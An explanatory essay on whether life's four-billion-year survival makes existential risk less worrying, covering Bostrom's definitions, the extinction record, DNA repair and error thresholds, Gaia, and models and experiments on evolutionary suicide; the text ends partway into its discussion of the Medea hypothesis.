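# Does the long survival of life make existential risk less worrying?

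## The argument and the three things that can survive

Life has existed on Earth for roughly four billion years. Asteroids have struck the planet in that time, eruptions have upset its climate, and nearly every species that ever lived has died out, yet some living things have always come through. The study of existential risk is much younger. It took its name and its usual definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, who was writing about dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered viruses, that could destroy humanity or ruin its prospects for good. Some people who hear of these dangers take comfort from the long record of life. Their reasoning is the persistence argument:

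1. Living systems repair and copy themselves.
2. Life has survived every past catastrophe.
3. So life will very probably survive future catastrophes.
4. So existential threats are negligible.

Many writers who stress how tough life is stop at step 3, and some of them add that humanity may not survive.

The argument starts with self-maintenance, in which a living system keeps its organisation by continually repairing and replacing its material. Copying lets that organisation outlast any single organism. Any one cell will die, but if some copies survive a disaster somewhere, they can spread back into the places it emptied.

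The claim that life has survived everything so far rests on good evidence. All known cells share a genetic code, the machinery that builds proteins and a molecule, ATP, that carries energy. Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, take these shared features as evidence that all cells alive today descend from one ancestral population. If everything had died at some point after that population lived, its descendants would not be here. (An earlier form of life that failed completely could have left no trace in living cells, so the evidence for an unbroken run starts with the common ancestor.)

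Inferring future survival from past survival is an ordinary induction, but it has a special difficulty, because only planets where life survived have anyone to look back on the record. Even if the induction is sound, it doesn't follow that existential threats are negligible.

### The missing premise

Steps 1 to 3 are about life, but step 4 is about existential threats, so the argument needs a further premise that if life survives, the thing that existential risk endangers also survives.

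A little probability shows how much work this premise does. Let L be the event that life on Earth survives some period, and V the event that the things existential risk endangers survive it. Leave aside settlements on other planets and minds that are not alive. Then V cannot happen without L, and

P(V) = P(L) × P(V | L).

The record of life is evidence about P(L), the chance that life survives. It is evidence about P(V | L), the chance that the endangered things survive given that life does, only if someone gives a reason to connect them. To use invented numbers, if P(L) is 0.9999 and P(V | L) is 0.8, the chance of losing what matters is about 20 per cent. Making life indestructible would lower that figure by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

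A defender of the argument could support it by showing that humanity is as durable as life in general, or that intelligence would evolve again if humans died out. Someone could also hold that only the survival of life matters, which would make the premise true without further argument. But this changes the subject, because existential risk is not defined as the risk that all life ends.

### What existential risk covers

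Bostrom sorts risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly). People can recover from an endurable disaster or find ways to live with it, while a terminal disaster kills its victims or cripples them irreversibly. Existential risks are both global and terminal. He defines them as risks whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 essay *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* keeps both halves of the definition but requires the extinction to be premature and the potential to be for desirable future development.

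The definition centres on potential because humanity can lose its future without going extinct. Of the four classes of existential disaster in the 2002 paper, only "bangs" are sudden extinctions. In the other three, humanity might live on but never develop further ("crunches"), reach only a very narrow version of what was possible ("shrieks"), or give rise to a civilisation that gradually loses the things people value ("whimpers").

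Most global catastrophes fall well short of being existential. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) use the term "global catastrophe" loosely for serious damage to human well-being on a worldwide scale. An influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or a loss of 10 trillion dollars would qualify, but an earthquake that kills 10,000 people would not, and they deliberately leave the boundary between these vague. By this standard, the Black Death, the 1918 influenza and both world wars were all global catastrophes, and humanity recovered from each of them. Existential risks are the subset from which humanity could not recover. Bostrom's 2002 list of *endurable* global risks includes threats to the planet's biodiversity, so a disaster can do great harm to the biosphere (all living things on Earth, together with the places they inhabit) and still not be existential in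 his sense.

Human extinction is closer to what existential catastrophe means, but it isn't the same thing either. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) considers defining existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species and finds several problems. Humanity will end eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the worry has to be about a premature end. It also need not be a disaster if *Homo sapiens* evolves into a different species or another kind of being replaces it, so long as the successors are intelligent and sentient. Greaves revises the definition to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth, but points out that even this leaves out cases such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. She also notes that philosophers dispute how bad extinction would be, and that a few doubt it would be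 bad at all.

Sterilisation means the death of every living thing on a planet, microbes included. Moody and colleagues treat one event in Earth's history as sterilising, the collision that formed the Moon, which would have sterilised both of the bodies that merged. Steps 1 to 3 give reason to rule out only sterilisation, and most of the scenarios that worry people who study existential risk do not require it.

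### Life, lineages and valued structures

When people say that "life" or "we" will survive, they may have any of three things in mind.

Life as such survives if anything at all is alive. A single surviving species of bacterium would be enough.

Lineages, meaning lines of descent such as a species or a group of related species, have a far worse survival record than life as a whole. Bostrom cites an estimate that 99 per cent of all species that ever lived are extinct, and most of them died out without a great catastrophe. Marshall, Reddin and Dunhill (2023), in *Forty years later*, a review of research on mass extinctions, give a median species lifespan of about two million years. At a constant rate of loss, some 90 per cent of the species alive at a given moment will be gone 7.4 million years later. Some of these losses are only changes of name, because a population may change so much that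 palaeontologists give its later members a new one. Greaves's point about successor species implies that the same caution applies to humans, since the name *Homo sapiens* could drop out of use without anybody having died early.

Valued structures are the persons, minds, cultures, knowledge and institutions whose loss would make a catastrophe bad. They depend on particular lineages, so far mostly the human one, but a lineage's survival does not guarantee theirs. A language can vanish even while all its speakers' descendants thrive. Bacteria carry no languages, legal systems or proofs of Pythagoras' theorem, so they cannot preserve these things, however faithfully they copy themselves.

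Suppose a catastrophe kills every animal, plant and fungus on Earth and leaves only microbes, in the seabed and deep in the rock. A hundred million years later, their descendants are still dividing. Life has maintained itself as step 1 describes, and the prediction of step 3 has come true. But the human lineage has ended, and everything people built, knew or cared about is gone. Unless intelligence evolves again, this is about as complete as an existential catastrophe could be.

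The table compares that planet with some other outcomes. The pandemic comes from Bostrom and Cirkovic's examples, and Greaves discusses the tyranny, the successors and the settlements.

| Outcome | Life as such | Human lineage | Valued structures | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1918 influenza pandemic | survives | survives | mostly survive | no |
| A permanent, oppressive world tyranny | survives | survives | largely lost | yes |
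| Intelligent, sentient successors replace humans | survives | may end | can survive | not necessarily |
| Only microbes remain | survives | ends | lost | yes |
| Earth is sterile, but people flourish on other planets | ends on Earth | survives | survive | no |
| Earth is sterile and nobody has left | ends | ends | lost | yes |

Life as such survives in two of the three catastrophes, and Earth is lifeless in one outcome that is not a catastrophe. Knowing whether life survives on Earth is therefore very little help in judging whether an existential catastrophe has happened.

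### The record, and the meaning of "mass extinction"

The usual figure of four billion years refers to the last universal common ancestor, or LUCA, the population from which all living cells descend. Moody and colleagues estimate that it lived about 4.2 billion years ago. They compared genes that had already duplicated before LUCA's time, so LUCA appears twice in each gene's family tree and one fossil date can calibrate two branching points. Their main interval runs from 4.09 to 4.33 billion years, and a more cautious composite range runs from 3.94 to 4.52 billion. In their reconstruction, LUCA had about 2,600 proteins, much like a modern bacterium, as well as an early immune system, and it lived among other microbes. Life outlasted particular lineages from very early on, since those neighbours have no known descendants today, though some of their genes may survive in other lineages.

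The date is uncertain. Moody and colleagues used the Moon-forming collision, which they placed about 4.51 billion years ago, as their upper age limit. Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, reports a newer date for the collision of about 4.36 billion years ago. If the newer date is right, the oldest dates in the composite range are impossible and life must have started quickly. Westall finds only tenuous signs of life in rocks 3.7 to 3.8 billion years old, and abundant signs from 3.5 billion years ago. This uncertainty barely weakens the persistence argument, since 3.5 billion years is also a very long time for life to have survived.

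*Causes of global extinctions in the history of life* gives rounded dates for the five largest animal extinctions: 440, 380, 260, 200 and 65 million years ago. Geologists now usually put the end-Permian event nearer 252 million years ago and the end-Cretaceous nearer 66 million. The probable triggers below come from Algeo and Shen's *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation* (2023). They regard the impact and the two volcanic cases as well established, and the role of land plants as the best explanation for the other two.

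| Years ago | Event | Probable trigger |
|---|---|---|
| about 4.2 billion | Last universal common ancestor | |
| 2.4–2.3 billion | Great Oxidation Event: oxygen builds up in the environment | |
| somewhat over 500 million | Animal fossils become common | |
| about 440 million | Late Ordovician extinction | early land plants |
| about 380 million | Late Devonian extinction | spread of larger land plants |
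| about 252 million | End-Permian extinction | volcanic eruptions in Siberia |
| about 200 million | End-Triassic extinction | volcanic eruptions around the young Atlantic |
| about 66 million | End-Cretaceous extinction | asteroid or comet impact |
| about 300,000 | *Homo sapiens* | |

More than four-fifths of this history passed before the earliest undisputed animal fossils formed. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 1/14,000 of it.

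"Mass extinction" is an imprecise term. Marshall and colleagues use it for an interval whose extinction rate stands out from those of neighbouring intervals, with no fixed threshold. Other writers require the loss of about three-quarters of species. Marshall and colleagues reply that this figure merely describes events that palaeontologists had already picked out on other grounds, and it may not describe them well. The popular estimate that 96 per cent of marine species died in the end-Permian, the worst of the five mass extinctions, was the upper limit of an early calculation. A later, more careful calculation gives 81 per cent and puts the other four events below 75 per cent.

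The number five is a convention too. The palaeontologists David Raup and Jack Sepkoski singled out the "Big Five" in 1982 because they believed these extinctions stood apart statistically from ordinary extinction. Later work found a continuum from the smallest events to the largest. Algeo and Shen mention about 15 lesser crises that might qualify, and *A Sixth Mass Extinction?* cites a tally of up to 64 possible events.

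All these figures concern animals, mostly marine ones with parts that fossilise well. Palaeontologists count the genera that vanish and estimate species losses from those counts. So although the end-Permian event may have killed four-fifths of marine animal species, it came nowhere near sterilising the Earth, and it rightly counts as a survival in step 2 of the persistence argument. It also wiped out the trilobites, which had lived in the seas for about 270 million years.

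### The same record as a reason for concern

People also use the long history of life to argue for more worry. The astronomer Martin Rees (2008), in his *Foreword* to Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, writes that Earth should remain habitable for another billion years, but suggests that this century may still be a defining one. On that view, a mistake made now matters more because life has such a long past and possibly a long future. Others attribute life's survival so far to luck, or point to the 99 per cent of species that did not last. The two sides disagree on four questions. How much can a record of survival prove, when only survivors can examine it? What would it take to kill everything on Earth? Does the durability of life extend to humanity and the things humans value? If humans died out, would another species evolve that could build a technological civilisation?

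## The view that life maintains itself and will survive any catastrophe

People who expect life to survive any catastrophe can cite evidence at every scale, from single molecules to the whole planet. The best measurements come from inside the cell, where damage and repair never stop.

### Repair, turnover and copying

DNA breaks down all the time. Each of its two strands is a chain of units called bases, whose order carries the genetic information, and water in the cell slowly breaks the bonds that hold the bases in place. BioNumbers' *Number of DNA depurinations*, a database entry based on a 1993 paper by the chemist Tomas Lindahl, gives a loss of 2,000 to 10,000 purines (two of the four kinds of base) per human cell per day. A more recent review, *Repair and regeneration across the lifespan*, gives 10,000 to 50,000 lost bases of all kinds. Estimates of total damage also vary. *Databases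 and Bioinformatics Tools for the Study of DNA Repair* gives 20,000 injuries a day from causes inside a mammalian cell, or about one every four seconds, and *Balancing DNA repair to prevent ageing and cancer* gives 70,000 a day for a typical human cell.

Cells can undo most of this damage because the two strands of DNA carry matching information. Repair enzymes recognise a missing or altered base, cut out the faulty stretch and fill the gap by reading the opposite strand. A healthy man's body carries out between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ repairs a day, according to *Databases and Bioinformatics Tools for the Study of DNA Repair*. The range is only a rough guide, because the lower number fits the paper's count of 20,000 injuries in each of 10¹² cells, but the upper one would need about a million repairs per cell.

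Cells also take apart components that still work. *Selectively advantageous instability in biotic and pre-biotic systems* (2024) reviews why this apparent waste helps them. Many of the proteins that switch genes on and off are short-lived, which lets a cell adjust its behaviour quickly when its surroundings change. Steady breakdown and replacement also clear out damaged molecules. The minimal set of genes for a viable cell includes genes for enzymes that cut up proteins and for one that cuts up DNA or RNA, so even the simplest cells seem to need to break down parts of themselves to stay alive.

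Repair keeps a single cell alive, but a line of cells lasts only if each copies its DNA accurately. The enzyme that copies DNA sometimes inserts a wrong base. It usually stalls, backs up and removes the base, a step called proofreading. A separate system, mismatch repair, then checks the new strand for errors that proofreading missed. *Extended sequence context shapes mutational bias in Escherichia coli* (Jago, Green and colleagues, 2026) pooled 32 experiments on a common gut bacterium, including strains that lacked one or both checks. Strains without mismatch repair mutated about 120 times as fast as normal ones, and strains without proofreading about 4,000 times as fast.

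When every check works, very few errors remain. *Mutation Rate Inferred From Synonymous Substitutions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* reports a rate of 8.9 × 10⁻¹¹ errors per base pair per generation, based on 19 *E. coli* genomes sequenced from an experiment that ran for 40,000 generations. The estimate counts only mutations that leave proteins unchanged, because natural selection has little effect on those. The genome has about 4.64 million base pairs, so roughly one new cell in 2,400 carries a new error of this kind.

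### The error threshold

Copying has to be accurate because selection can remove only a limited number of errors. In the 1970s the German chemist Manfred Eigen calculated this limit, which also restricts how long a genome can be.

Suppose a population contains one best sequence of length L, which makes s copies for every copy that a mutant makes. If u is the chance of an error at each base, a copy is perfect with probability (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL) when u is small. The best sequence keeps its place only if its perfect copies outpace the mutants, so s × e^(−uL) must be greater than 1. Taking logarithms gives the longest sequence that selection can maintain:

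L ≈ ln s / u

*On the origin of the translation system and the genetic code* states the same idea as a rule of thumb: the expected number of errors per copy (u times L) should stay safely below one. Beyond the threshold, copying continues, but the best sequence is lost among mutants, along with the information it carries.

If u is 10⁻⁴, or one error in every 10,000 bases, and the best sequence copies itself twice as fast as the mutants, ln s is 0.69 and the limit is about 6,900 bases. Raising s to 10 increases the limit only to about 23,000, because the limit depends on the logarithm of s. Better accuracy helps much more, since cutting u to a tenth allows a genome ten times as long. The table gives the limit for several error rates. The rate in the third row is the normal *E. coli* rate multiplied by the factor of 4,000 that Jago and colleagues found.

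| Copying system | Error rate per base (u) | Longest genome if s = 2 | Longest genome if s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude copying of RNA | 10⁻² | 69 | 230 |
| The worked example | 10⁻⁴ | 6,900 | 23,000 |
| *E. coli* without proofreading | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 million | 6.5 million |
| Normal *E. coli* | 8.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 7.8 billion | 26 billion |

With s = 2, the limit for normal *E. coli* is about 1,700 times the length of its actual genome. Even if the best genome had only a 1 per cent advantage over the mutants, the limit would be about 110 million base pairs, or 24 times the actual length. *Hypercycle* gives the general rule that an organism's genome is about as long as the inverse of its error rate, but on these figures the *E. coli* genome is less than 1/2,000 of that length. Bacteria also have not reached the best accuracy that chemistry allows. *The mutational landscape of Bacillus subtilis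 conditional hypermutators* notes that experimenters have evolved strains with a tenth of the natural mutation rate. One explanation is that selection keeps lowering the rate until the benefit of any further reduction is too small to outweigh chance.

By the simple formula, if s is 2, the bacterium's genome is already too long without proofreading. Such strains do grow in the laboratory, though, because many mutations do no harm, while the formula treats them all as equally harmful. Takeuchi, Poorthuis and Hogeweg (2005) allowed for harmless mutations in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution*. If a fraction λ of mutations makes no difference, the limit becomes roughly ln s / (u(1 − λ)), so 40 per cent harmless mutations would raise it by two-thirds. They tested this on simulated RNA molecules 76 bases long, with s set to 10. The simple formula predicts that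 the best molecules will disappear at an error rate of about 3 per cent per base, and the revised one predicts 5 per cent. In the simulations, they disappeared at between 4.5 and 4.8 per cent.

The threshold must have been a serious obstacle for the earliest life. Accurate copying needs elaborate enzymes, which need long genomes, which a crude copier can't maintain. Szilágyi, Kun and Szathmáry (2014), in *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes*, offer a partial solution. An error rate of 1 per cent, which they consider optimistic for early molecules, allows only about 100 bases, but many useful RNA molecules are shorter. They examined 305 functional RNAs and calculated that all of them could survive copying at 99 per cent accuracy, which the best laboratory-made RNA copier had reached. A small genome would need a copier about ten times as accurate. How life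 made that step is still an open problem, but it did so long ago, and modern bacteria copy their genomes more accurately than the threshold requires.

### Numbers, variety and refuges

Repair enzymes cannot save a cell that is boiled. When a disaster is too violent for cells to repair the damage, life survives because related cells were living elsewhere.

Populations can recover very fast. A bacterium that divided once a day would have a trillion descendants after forty days if food and space lasted. Some organisms can also wait for better conditions. Certain bacteria form tough spores when food runs short, and many plants leave seeds in the soil. Tardigrades, animals about half a millimetre long, can dry out and revive. They are so hardy that physicists used them to calculate what it would take to sterilise the Earth.

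A species with varied members has a further advantage. In *A Darwinian Guide to Surviving the Anthropocene*, the evolutionary biologists Brooks and Agosta (2025) argue that natural selection removes only organisms that cannot reproduce where they are, so variants that solve no immediate problem build up while conditions are stable. When conditions change, some of these variants can cope, or they spread to places where they can. One of their examples is the spongy moth, which people brought from Eurasia to North America in 1869. It has since spread over more than 900,000 square kilometres, evolving as it spread, and can feed on over 300 species of tree. Foresters regard it as a disaster, but Brooks and Agosta see it as evolution working normally and point out that the land is still forested.

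They compare a varied ecosystem to an investor's portfolio, whose holdings seldom all do badly at once. To see how strong this effect can be, suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe has a 99 per cent chance of wiping out any one population of microbes, independently of the others. The chance that it wipes out all of n populations is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 populations and about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, or effectively zero, for 10,000. Microbes live in soil, in seawater, in animals' guts and deep inside rock, so there are far more than 10,000 populations.

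### Gaia and the weathering of rock

All those refuges are on one planet and would be useless if its oceans boiled away or froze to the bottom. Some people who think life is durable argue that life itself helps prevent this.

The English scientist James Lovelock developed the idea in the 1960s, when he was a consultant for NASA. Earth's air contains reactive gases in amounts that he thought chemistry and physics alone could not explain, and he concluded that living things must keep producing them. The American biologist Lynn Margulis had noticed that bacteria give off more than thirty different gases, and she became his main collaborator. As Margulis (1996), in *GAIA IS A TOUGH BITCH*, defines it, the Gaia hypothesis is that the sum of life produces and maintains the planet's temperature and the chemistry of the reactive gases in its lower atmosphere. (The novelist William Golding, Lovelock's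 neighbour, suggested the name, after the Greek earth goddess.)

Lovelock compared the planet to a mammal that keeps its body temperature steady while the weather changes. In both cases the explanation is negative feedback, in which a change sets off effects that reduce it, as with a thermostat.

The best-understood feedback of this kind on Earth involves rock and carbon dioxide. James Walker, Paul Hays and James Kasting described it in 1981, and it works as follows:

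1. Volcanoes release carbon dioxide, which traps heat.
2. Some of the gas dissolves in rain and makes it slightly acidic. The rain slowly dissolves silicate rocks, the commonest kind on land.
3. Rivers carry the dissolved calcium and carbon to the sea, where they end up in the shells of marine organisms. The shells sink and form limestone, which locks the carbon away.
4. If the planet warms, the rocks dissolve faster and more rain falls on them. This removes carbon dioxide more quickly than volcanoes supply it, and the planet cools.
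5. If the planet cools, the process slows down. Volcanic carbon dioxide accumulates, and the planet warms again.

This feedback probably helps explain how Earth has kept liquid water for most of its history, although the young Sun was only about 70 per cent as bright as it is now. But it takes hundreds of thousands of years to correct a disturbance, so it offers no protection against a nuclear war, an asteroid impact or this century's warming. It also depends only partly on life. Plant roots and soil microbes speed up the weathering, and sea creatures build the shells, but the chemistry would still happen without them, only more slowly. A critic of Gaia can accept every step of the feedback, and many scientists who accept it also point to times when living things made the planet less habitable.

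### Autopoiesis, from the cell to the biosphere

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed a theory of self-maintenance. They coined the word "autopoiesis", meaning self-production, for a system whose parts and processes produce the parts and processes it needs to exist. Freethink's *Why death matters* explains this with the cell membrane, which has to be in place for the cell to make the compounds that maintain it. Nobody builds a cell from outside, as an engineer builds a blender, and a living cell has no off switch. On this account, even a dormant seed is not off in the way an unused blender is.

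Margulis and her son, the writer Dorion Sagan, say there is little doubt that the Earth's whole living surface, which they call a "planetary patina", is autopoietic. They write in a passage from their book *Microcosmos* (1986), reproduced on organism.earth, that it seems to regulate itself "without regard for the individuals and species that compose it". It has lasted for more than three billion years while its species came and went.

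This is a large step from what Maturana and Varela said about cells. Evolution can explain how cells became good at maintaining themselves, since those that did it badly left fewer descendants. The Earth has no parents or offspring and has never competed with other planets, so if it regulates itself, it must have developed that ability in some other way. Lovelock was willing to call the Earth an organism, partly because he thought people would then treat it with more respect. Margulis disagreed, objecting that no organism eats its own waste, and preferred to call it one enormous ecosystem.

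Brooks and Agosta argue that the biosphere is full of living things but is not itself alive, and that nothing coordinates it. They blame popular versions of the Gaia hypothesis for the belief that nature would stay in perfect balance if people left it alone. They argue that life survives by "coping with change by changing".

Both sides expect life to last, but for nearly opposite reasons. In Margulis's view, the living world tends to hold conditions steady, which benefits the species that depend on them. Brooks and Agosta think the biosphere survives partly by replacing its members, which is less reassuring for humans, who could be among those replaced.

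### What its defenders conclude about humanity

Margulis was as confident as anyone that life would survive. In *Life on Earth doesn't need us*, an article for the *Independent*, Margulis (1998) writes that Gaia is "not at all threatened by humans" and calls the idea that people could destroy all life "ludicrous". She mentions the bacteria that thrive around deep-sea volcanic vents and in the water tanks of nuclear power plants. But she thinks humanity may be close to causing its own extinction. She says that populations that grow without limit always collapse, whether they are bacteria, locusts or people, and that human toughness is a delusion. She wants people to stop thinking they are saving the planet and to protect themselves from themselves.

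Some critics feared that the Gaia hypothesis would give industry a licence to pollute by implying that the planet would clean up any mess. Margulis agrees that the planet probably would, but expects it to do so in a world without people.

She goes further than her evidence when she expects most other species, including whales and birds, to carry on after humans have gone, because her examples of indestructible life are microbes. Those species might carry on if whatever killed humans did little harm to other life. But a catastrophe such as a large asteroid impact could kill off much else along with humanity, and the survival of bacteria in a reactor tank is no evidence that whales would live through it.

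Brooks and Agosta are also confident about life and alarmed about people, though their alarm is milder. They write that evolution is the only process by which the biosphere has survived past upheavals, and that it "has never failed". This is true if the survival of anything at all counts as success, and they accept that every complex system has a threshold beyond which it can no longer absorb shocks. They also say that humanity "faces an existential crisis", but they think climate change threatens technologically advanced civilisation, not the survival of the biosphere or *Homo sapiens*. They think that if people fail to act and civilisation collapses, enough survivors and remnants of technology will probably remain for people to rebuild.

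Such a collapse would be existential in Bostrom's sense only if the survivors never rebuilt, and Brooks and Agosta give little argument that they would rebuild. Brooks and Agosta come closer than Margulis does to saying that people can relax about extinction, but their claim about human survivors does not follow from the biosphere's long survival.

Many people know this view from Michael Crichton's novel *Jurassic Park* (1990), in which the mathematician Ian Malcolm gives a speech about how much the planet has already been through. He says that even if radiation killed every plant and animal and the Earth stayed radioactive for a hundred thousand years, life would survive somewhere, under the soil or frozen in the Arctic ice, and would then spread again. Malcolm says in the same conversation that it is humans who are in jeopardy, but readers sometimes quote the speech to rebuke people who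 worry about global disasters.

Margulis, Brooks and Agosta, and Crichton's mathematician all stop at step 3 of the persistence argument. The full argument, which concludes that existential threats are negligible, is therefore a reconstruction. It combines premises they defend with the reassurance some readers draw from those premises.

### The older belief that nature would replace us

In earlier centuries, people commonly took this kind of comfort about humanity itself. The philosopher Émile Torres, in *Human Extinction* (2024), divides the history of the subject into five "existential moods", each a different answer to whether humans could disappear. According to the summary on GLOBAÏA's page on existential risks, the first mood lasted about 2,500 years, and most people in that time found human extinction more unthinkable than frightening. There were many Western stories of floods and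 last judgements, but in all of them somebody survived, the world began again, or people continued in some other form.

In *X-Risk* (2020), the historian Thomas Moynihan traces part of this confidence to an old philosophical principle that nature eventually fulfils every real possibility. On this view, any kind of creature that could exist would exist sooner or later, so its loss could never be final. Many educated people also assumed that other planets had inhabitants much like humans. Even geologists who knew that species died out could think this way. In 1830 Charles Lyell suggested that if the climate of an earlier age came back, the iguanodon might return to the woods and the ichthyosaur to the sea.

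According to Torres, this confidence weakened as scientists found ways humanity could end. In the 1850s physicists realised that the universe was running out of usable energy. The atomic bomb came in 1945, and in 1980 researchers found evidence that an asteroid impact had caused a global extinction. Darwin's theory also removed the reason to expect lost species to return, since evolution does not have to produce any particular form of life. If lost species did return, the persistence argument would have most of its missing premise, because the survival of life would guarantee the eventual return of people, though not of anything they had made.

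### Life as a precarious process

The theory of autopoiesis also contains an objection to the view it seems to support. Varela described life as in a "precarious condition". Unlike a rock, which can last a billion years without doing anything, a cell lasts only as long as it keeps producing itself. If its membrane or protein-making machinery stops working for long, it dies. Freethink even treats the capacity to die as the basic property of living things. Step 1 of the persistence argument presents self-maintenance as a strength, but for Varela it is also a need that every organism eventually fails to meet.

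The mortality of cells does not by itself show that life as a whole is mortal, because populations can outlive their members. The cells that were alive a billion years ago have all died or divided, but their descendants are still here.

But a population consists of precarious things, and it has no other way to continue than through them. If every member stops at once, nothing remains that could restart the process, because today all cells come from other cells. The earlier calculation left this out when it treated the fates of separate populations as independent. Let c be the probability of an event that kills every population together, wherever it lives, and let d be the chance that a lesser catastrophe kills any one of n populations. The chance that all life dies is then

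c + (1 − c) × dⁿ.

Adding populations makes the second term vanishingly small but does not change c. If c is one in a million, the risk to life stays at about one in a million whether there are ten thousand populations of microbes or ten trillion.

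## The view that life has been lucky and can destroy itself

Life itself might kill every population together. The Swedish entrepreneur Kristian Rönn, in *The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation*, argues that evolution can produce organisms that ruin the environment for themselves and everything around them. If so, life on Earth may have lasted four billion years only because no such organism has yet done enough damage to end it.

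Rönn starts from the fact that natural selection has no foresight. A trait spreads if its bearers leave more offspring than their neighbours, even if everyone is worse off once the trait is common. A cancer cell, for example, divides faster than the cells around it, spreads through the body and then dies with it. Animals have evolved defences against cancer because those with better defences left more young. But the Earth has no rivals or offspring, so it can't have evolved defences against a destructive species in the same way.

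He borrows an image from Bostrom, who compared inventions to balls drawn from an urn. In Rönn's version the balls are evolutionary innovations. White balls, such as the first many-celled bodies, lead to richer life. Grey balls, such as viruses and parasites, do harm that life can survive. A black ball is a "kamikaze mutation" that ends all life. Past draws can't reveal how many black balls the urn holds, since nobody would be around to record one. (Rönn illustrates this with a thought experiment about isolated rooms, only one of which still has anything alive in it.)

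Rönn says he doesn't know how likely the hypothesis is, but he offers four kinds of evidence for it: species that evolve their way to extinction, past mass extinctions, the apparent absence of aliens, and the dangers humans now pose to themselves. The last two don't help much, because the absence of aliens could mean that life rarely starts, and a nuclear war would threaten people far more than microbes. The first two deserve a closer look, because biologists and geologists can study how the damage happens.

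### Evolutionary suicide in a model

Biologists speak of evolutionary suicide when natural selection drives a population extinct. Matsuda and Abrams (1994), in *Timid Consumers*, found the earliest example, in a mathematical model of a prey species that has to expose itself to predators in order to feed. Vitale and Kisdi (2018), in *Evolutionary suicide of prey*, write the model as

dn/dt = n × [B(c) − d − δn − cβp / (1 + cβhn)]

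Here n is the density of prey, c is their foraging effort, and p is the fixed density of predators. B(c) is the birth rate, which rises with foraging because well-fed animals have more young. The terms d and δn cover deaths from other causes, including crowding. The last term is the risk from predators, where β measures how easily predators catch prey and h is the time they need to eat and digest each one.

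Predators don't hunt while they are eating, so each prey animal is fairly safe when prey are plentiful and most predators are busy. Once prey become scarce, nearly all the predators are searching, and each animal is in more danger. A population that falls below a certain density therefore loses animals faster than it can replace them.

Suppose an animal is born that forages slightly less than the others. It has fewer young, but predators are less likely to catch it, and if there are enough predators it does better overall. As its descendants take over, the population breeds more slowly and shrinks. More predators are then searching for prey, so being even more timid becomes an advantage.

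The table shows this calculation for a predator density of 0.4784, using Matsuda and Abrams's values for the prey (d = 0.1, δ = 0.25, β = h = 1 and B(c) = c/(1 + c)). The units are arbitrary.

| Foraging effort (c) | Density at which the prey settle | Density below which they die out |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 1.92 | 0.63 |
| 3.0 | 1.62 | 0.65 |
| 2.5 | 1.39 | 0.67 |
| 2.1 | 1.08 | 0.75 |
| 1.9 | none | they always die out |

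In each of the first four rows, an animal slightly more timid than the rest leaves more offspring, so selection steadily reduces foraging. The two densities are equal when foraging falls to about 2.0, and below that level no population can last, whatever its size.

Evolutionary suicide in the model requires predators that can live mainly on some other species. Vitale and Kisdi explain that if the predators ate only this prey, they would become scarcer along with it, and evolutionary suicide could not happen. This is almost the opposite of Rönn's claim that the predators die out too if they depend on this prey. The model therefore shows how selection can destroy one lineage while others survive, but it does not show how all life could die out.

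### Bacteria that poison themselves

Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018), in *Ecological suicide in microbes*, observed something similar in the laboratory. They grew a species of the soil bacterium *Paenibacillus* in a liquid containing 1 per cent glucose. As the bacteria fed, they released acids that lowered the liquid's pH from neutral to about 4, which is too acidic for them to survive. Within 24 hours the researchers could find no living cells.

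To check that the acid was killing the bacteria, the researchers added a buffer, a chemical that resists changes in acidity. A little buffer slowed the deaths, and a lot prevented them. With an intermediate amount, only the populations that started out dense died. Moderate doses of an antibiotic, alcohol or salt could also save the bacteria by slowing their growth, so that they made less acid.

From a collection of 119 strains of soil bacteria, Ratzke and colleagues then tested those that changed acidity most. Five of the 21 strains they report results for killed themselves without enough buffer. Bacteria can also die out by making their surroundings too alkaline rather than too acidic, as *Pseudomonas veronii* does in *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions*. Ratzke and colleagues suggest that this behaviour evolved because a cell that burns glucose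 quickly outgrows a neighbour that burns it more slowly, even if both die later. This is a guess, since they didn't observe the behaviour evolving.

Experiments on cheating come closer to Rönn's account. When the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* starves, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound, where a small minority become tough spores and many of the others die. Cheater strains make few spores on their own but more than their share when mixed with normal cells. Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, put such mixtures through repeated rounds of starvation and regrowth. Some cheaters persisted, while others caused their own extinction. According to *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, cheaters have spread quickly in many laboratory experiments and have sometimes caused a whole population to crash or die out.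 Extinction is only one of several outcomes, although Rönn describes it as the colony's eventual fate.

All these populations lived in laboratory vessels with few or no other species, and the presence of other species can greatly affect survival. In *Co-cultivation rescues suicidal Paenibacillus amylolyticus swarms*, Ronin, Hansen and Burmølle (2025) grew another acid-producing *Paenibacillus* on plates. After three days alone, far fewer of its cells could still grow, and moving them to a less acidic liquid didn't revive them. Many more cells stayed healthy when it shared the plate with *Stenotrophomonas maltophilia*, which makes its surroundings more alkaline. In *Two-tiered mutualism improves survival and competitiveness of cross-feeding soil bacteria*, a *Bacillus* strain that almost wiped itself out in two days when grown alone survived alongside a *Delftia* strain that kept the liquid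 at about pH 7.9.

### The Medea hypothesis

In *The Medea Hypothesis* (2009), the American palaeontologist Peter Ward argues that living things have repeatedly made the planet less habitable and caused many of the mass extinctions. He named the hypothesis after Medea, who killed her own children in Greek myth, as a reply to Lovelock and Margulis's Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things keep the planet habitable.

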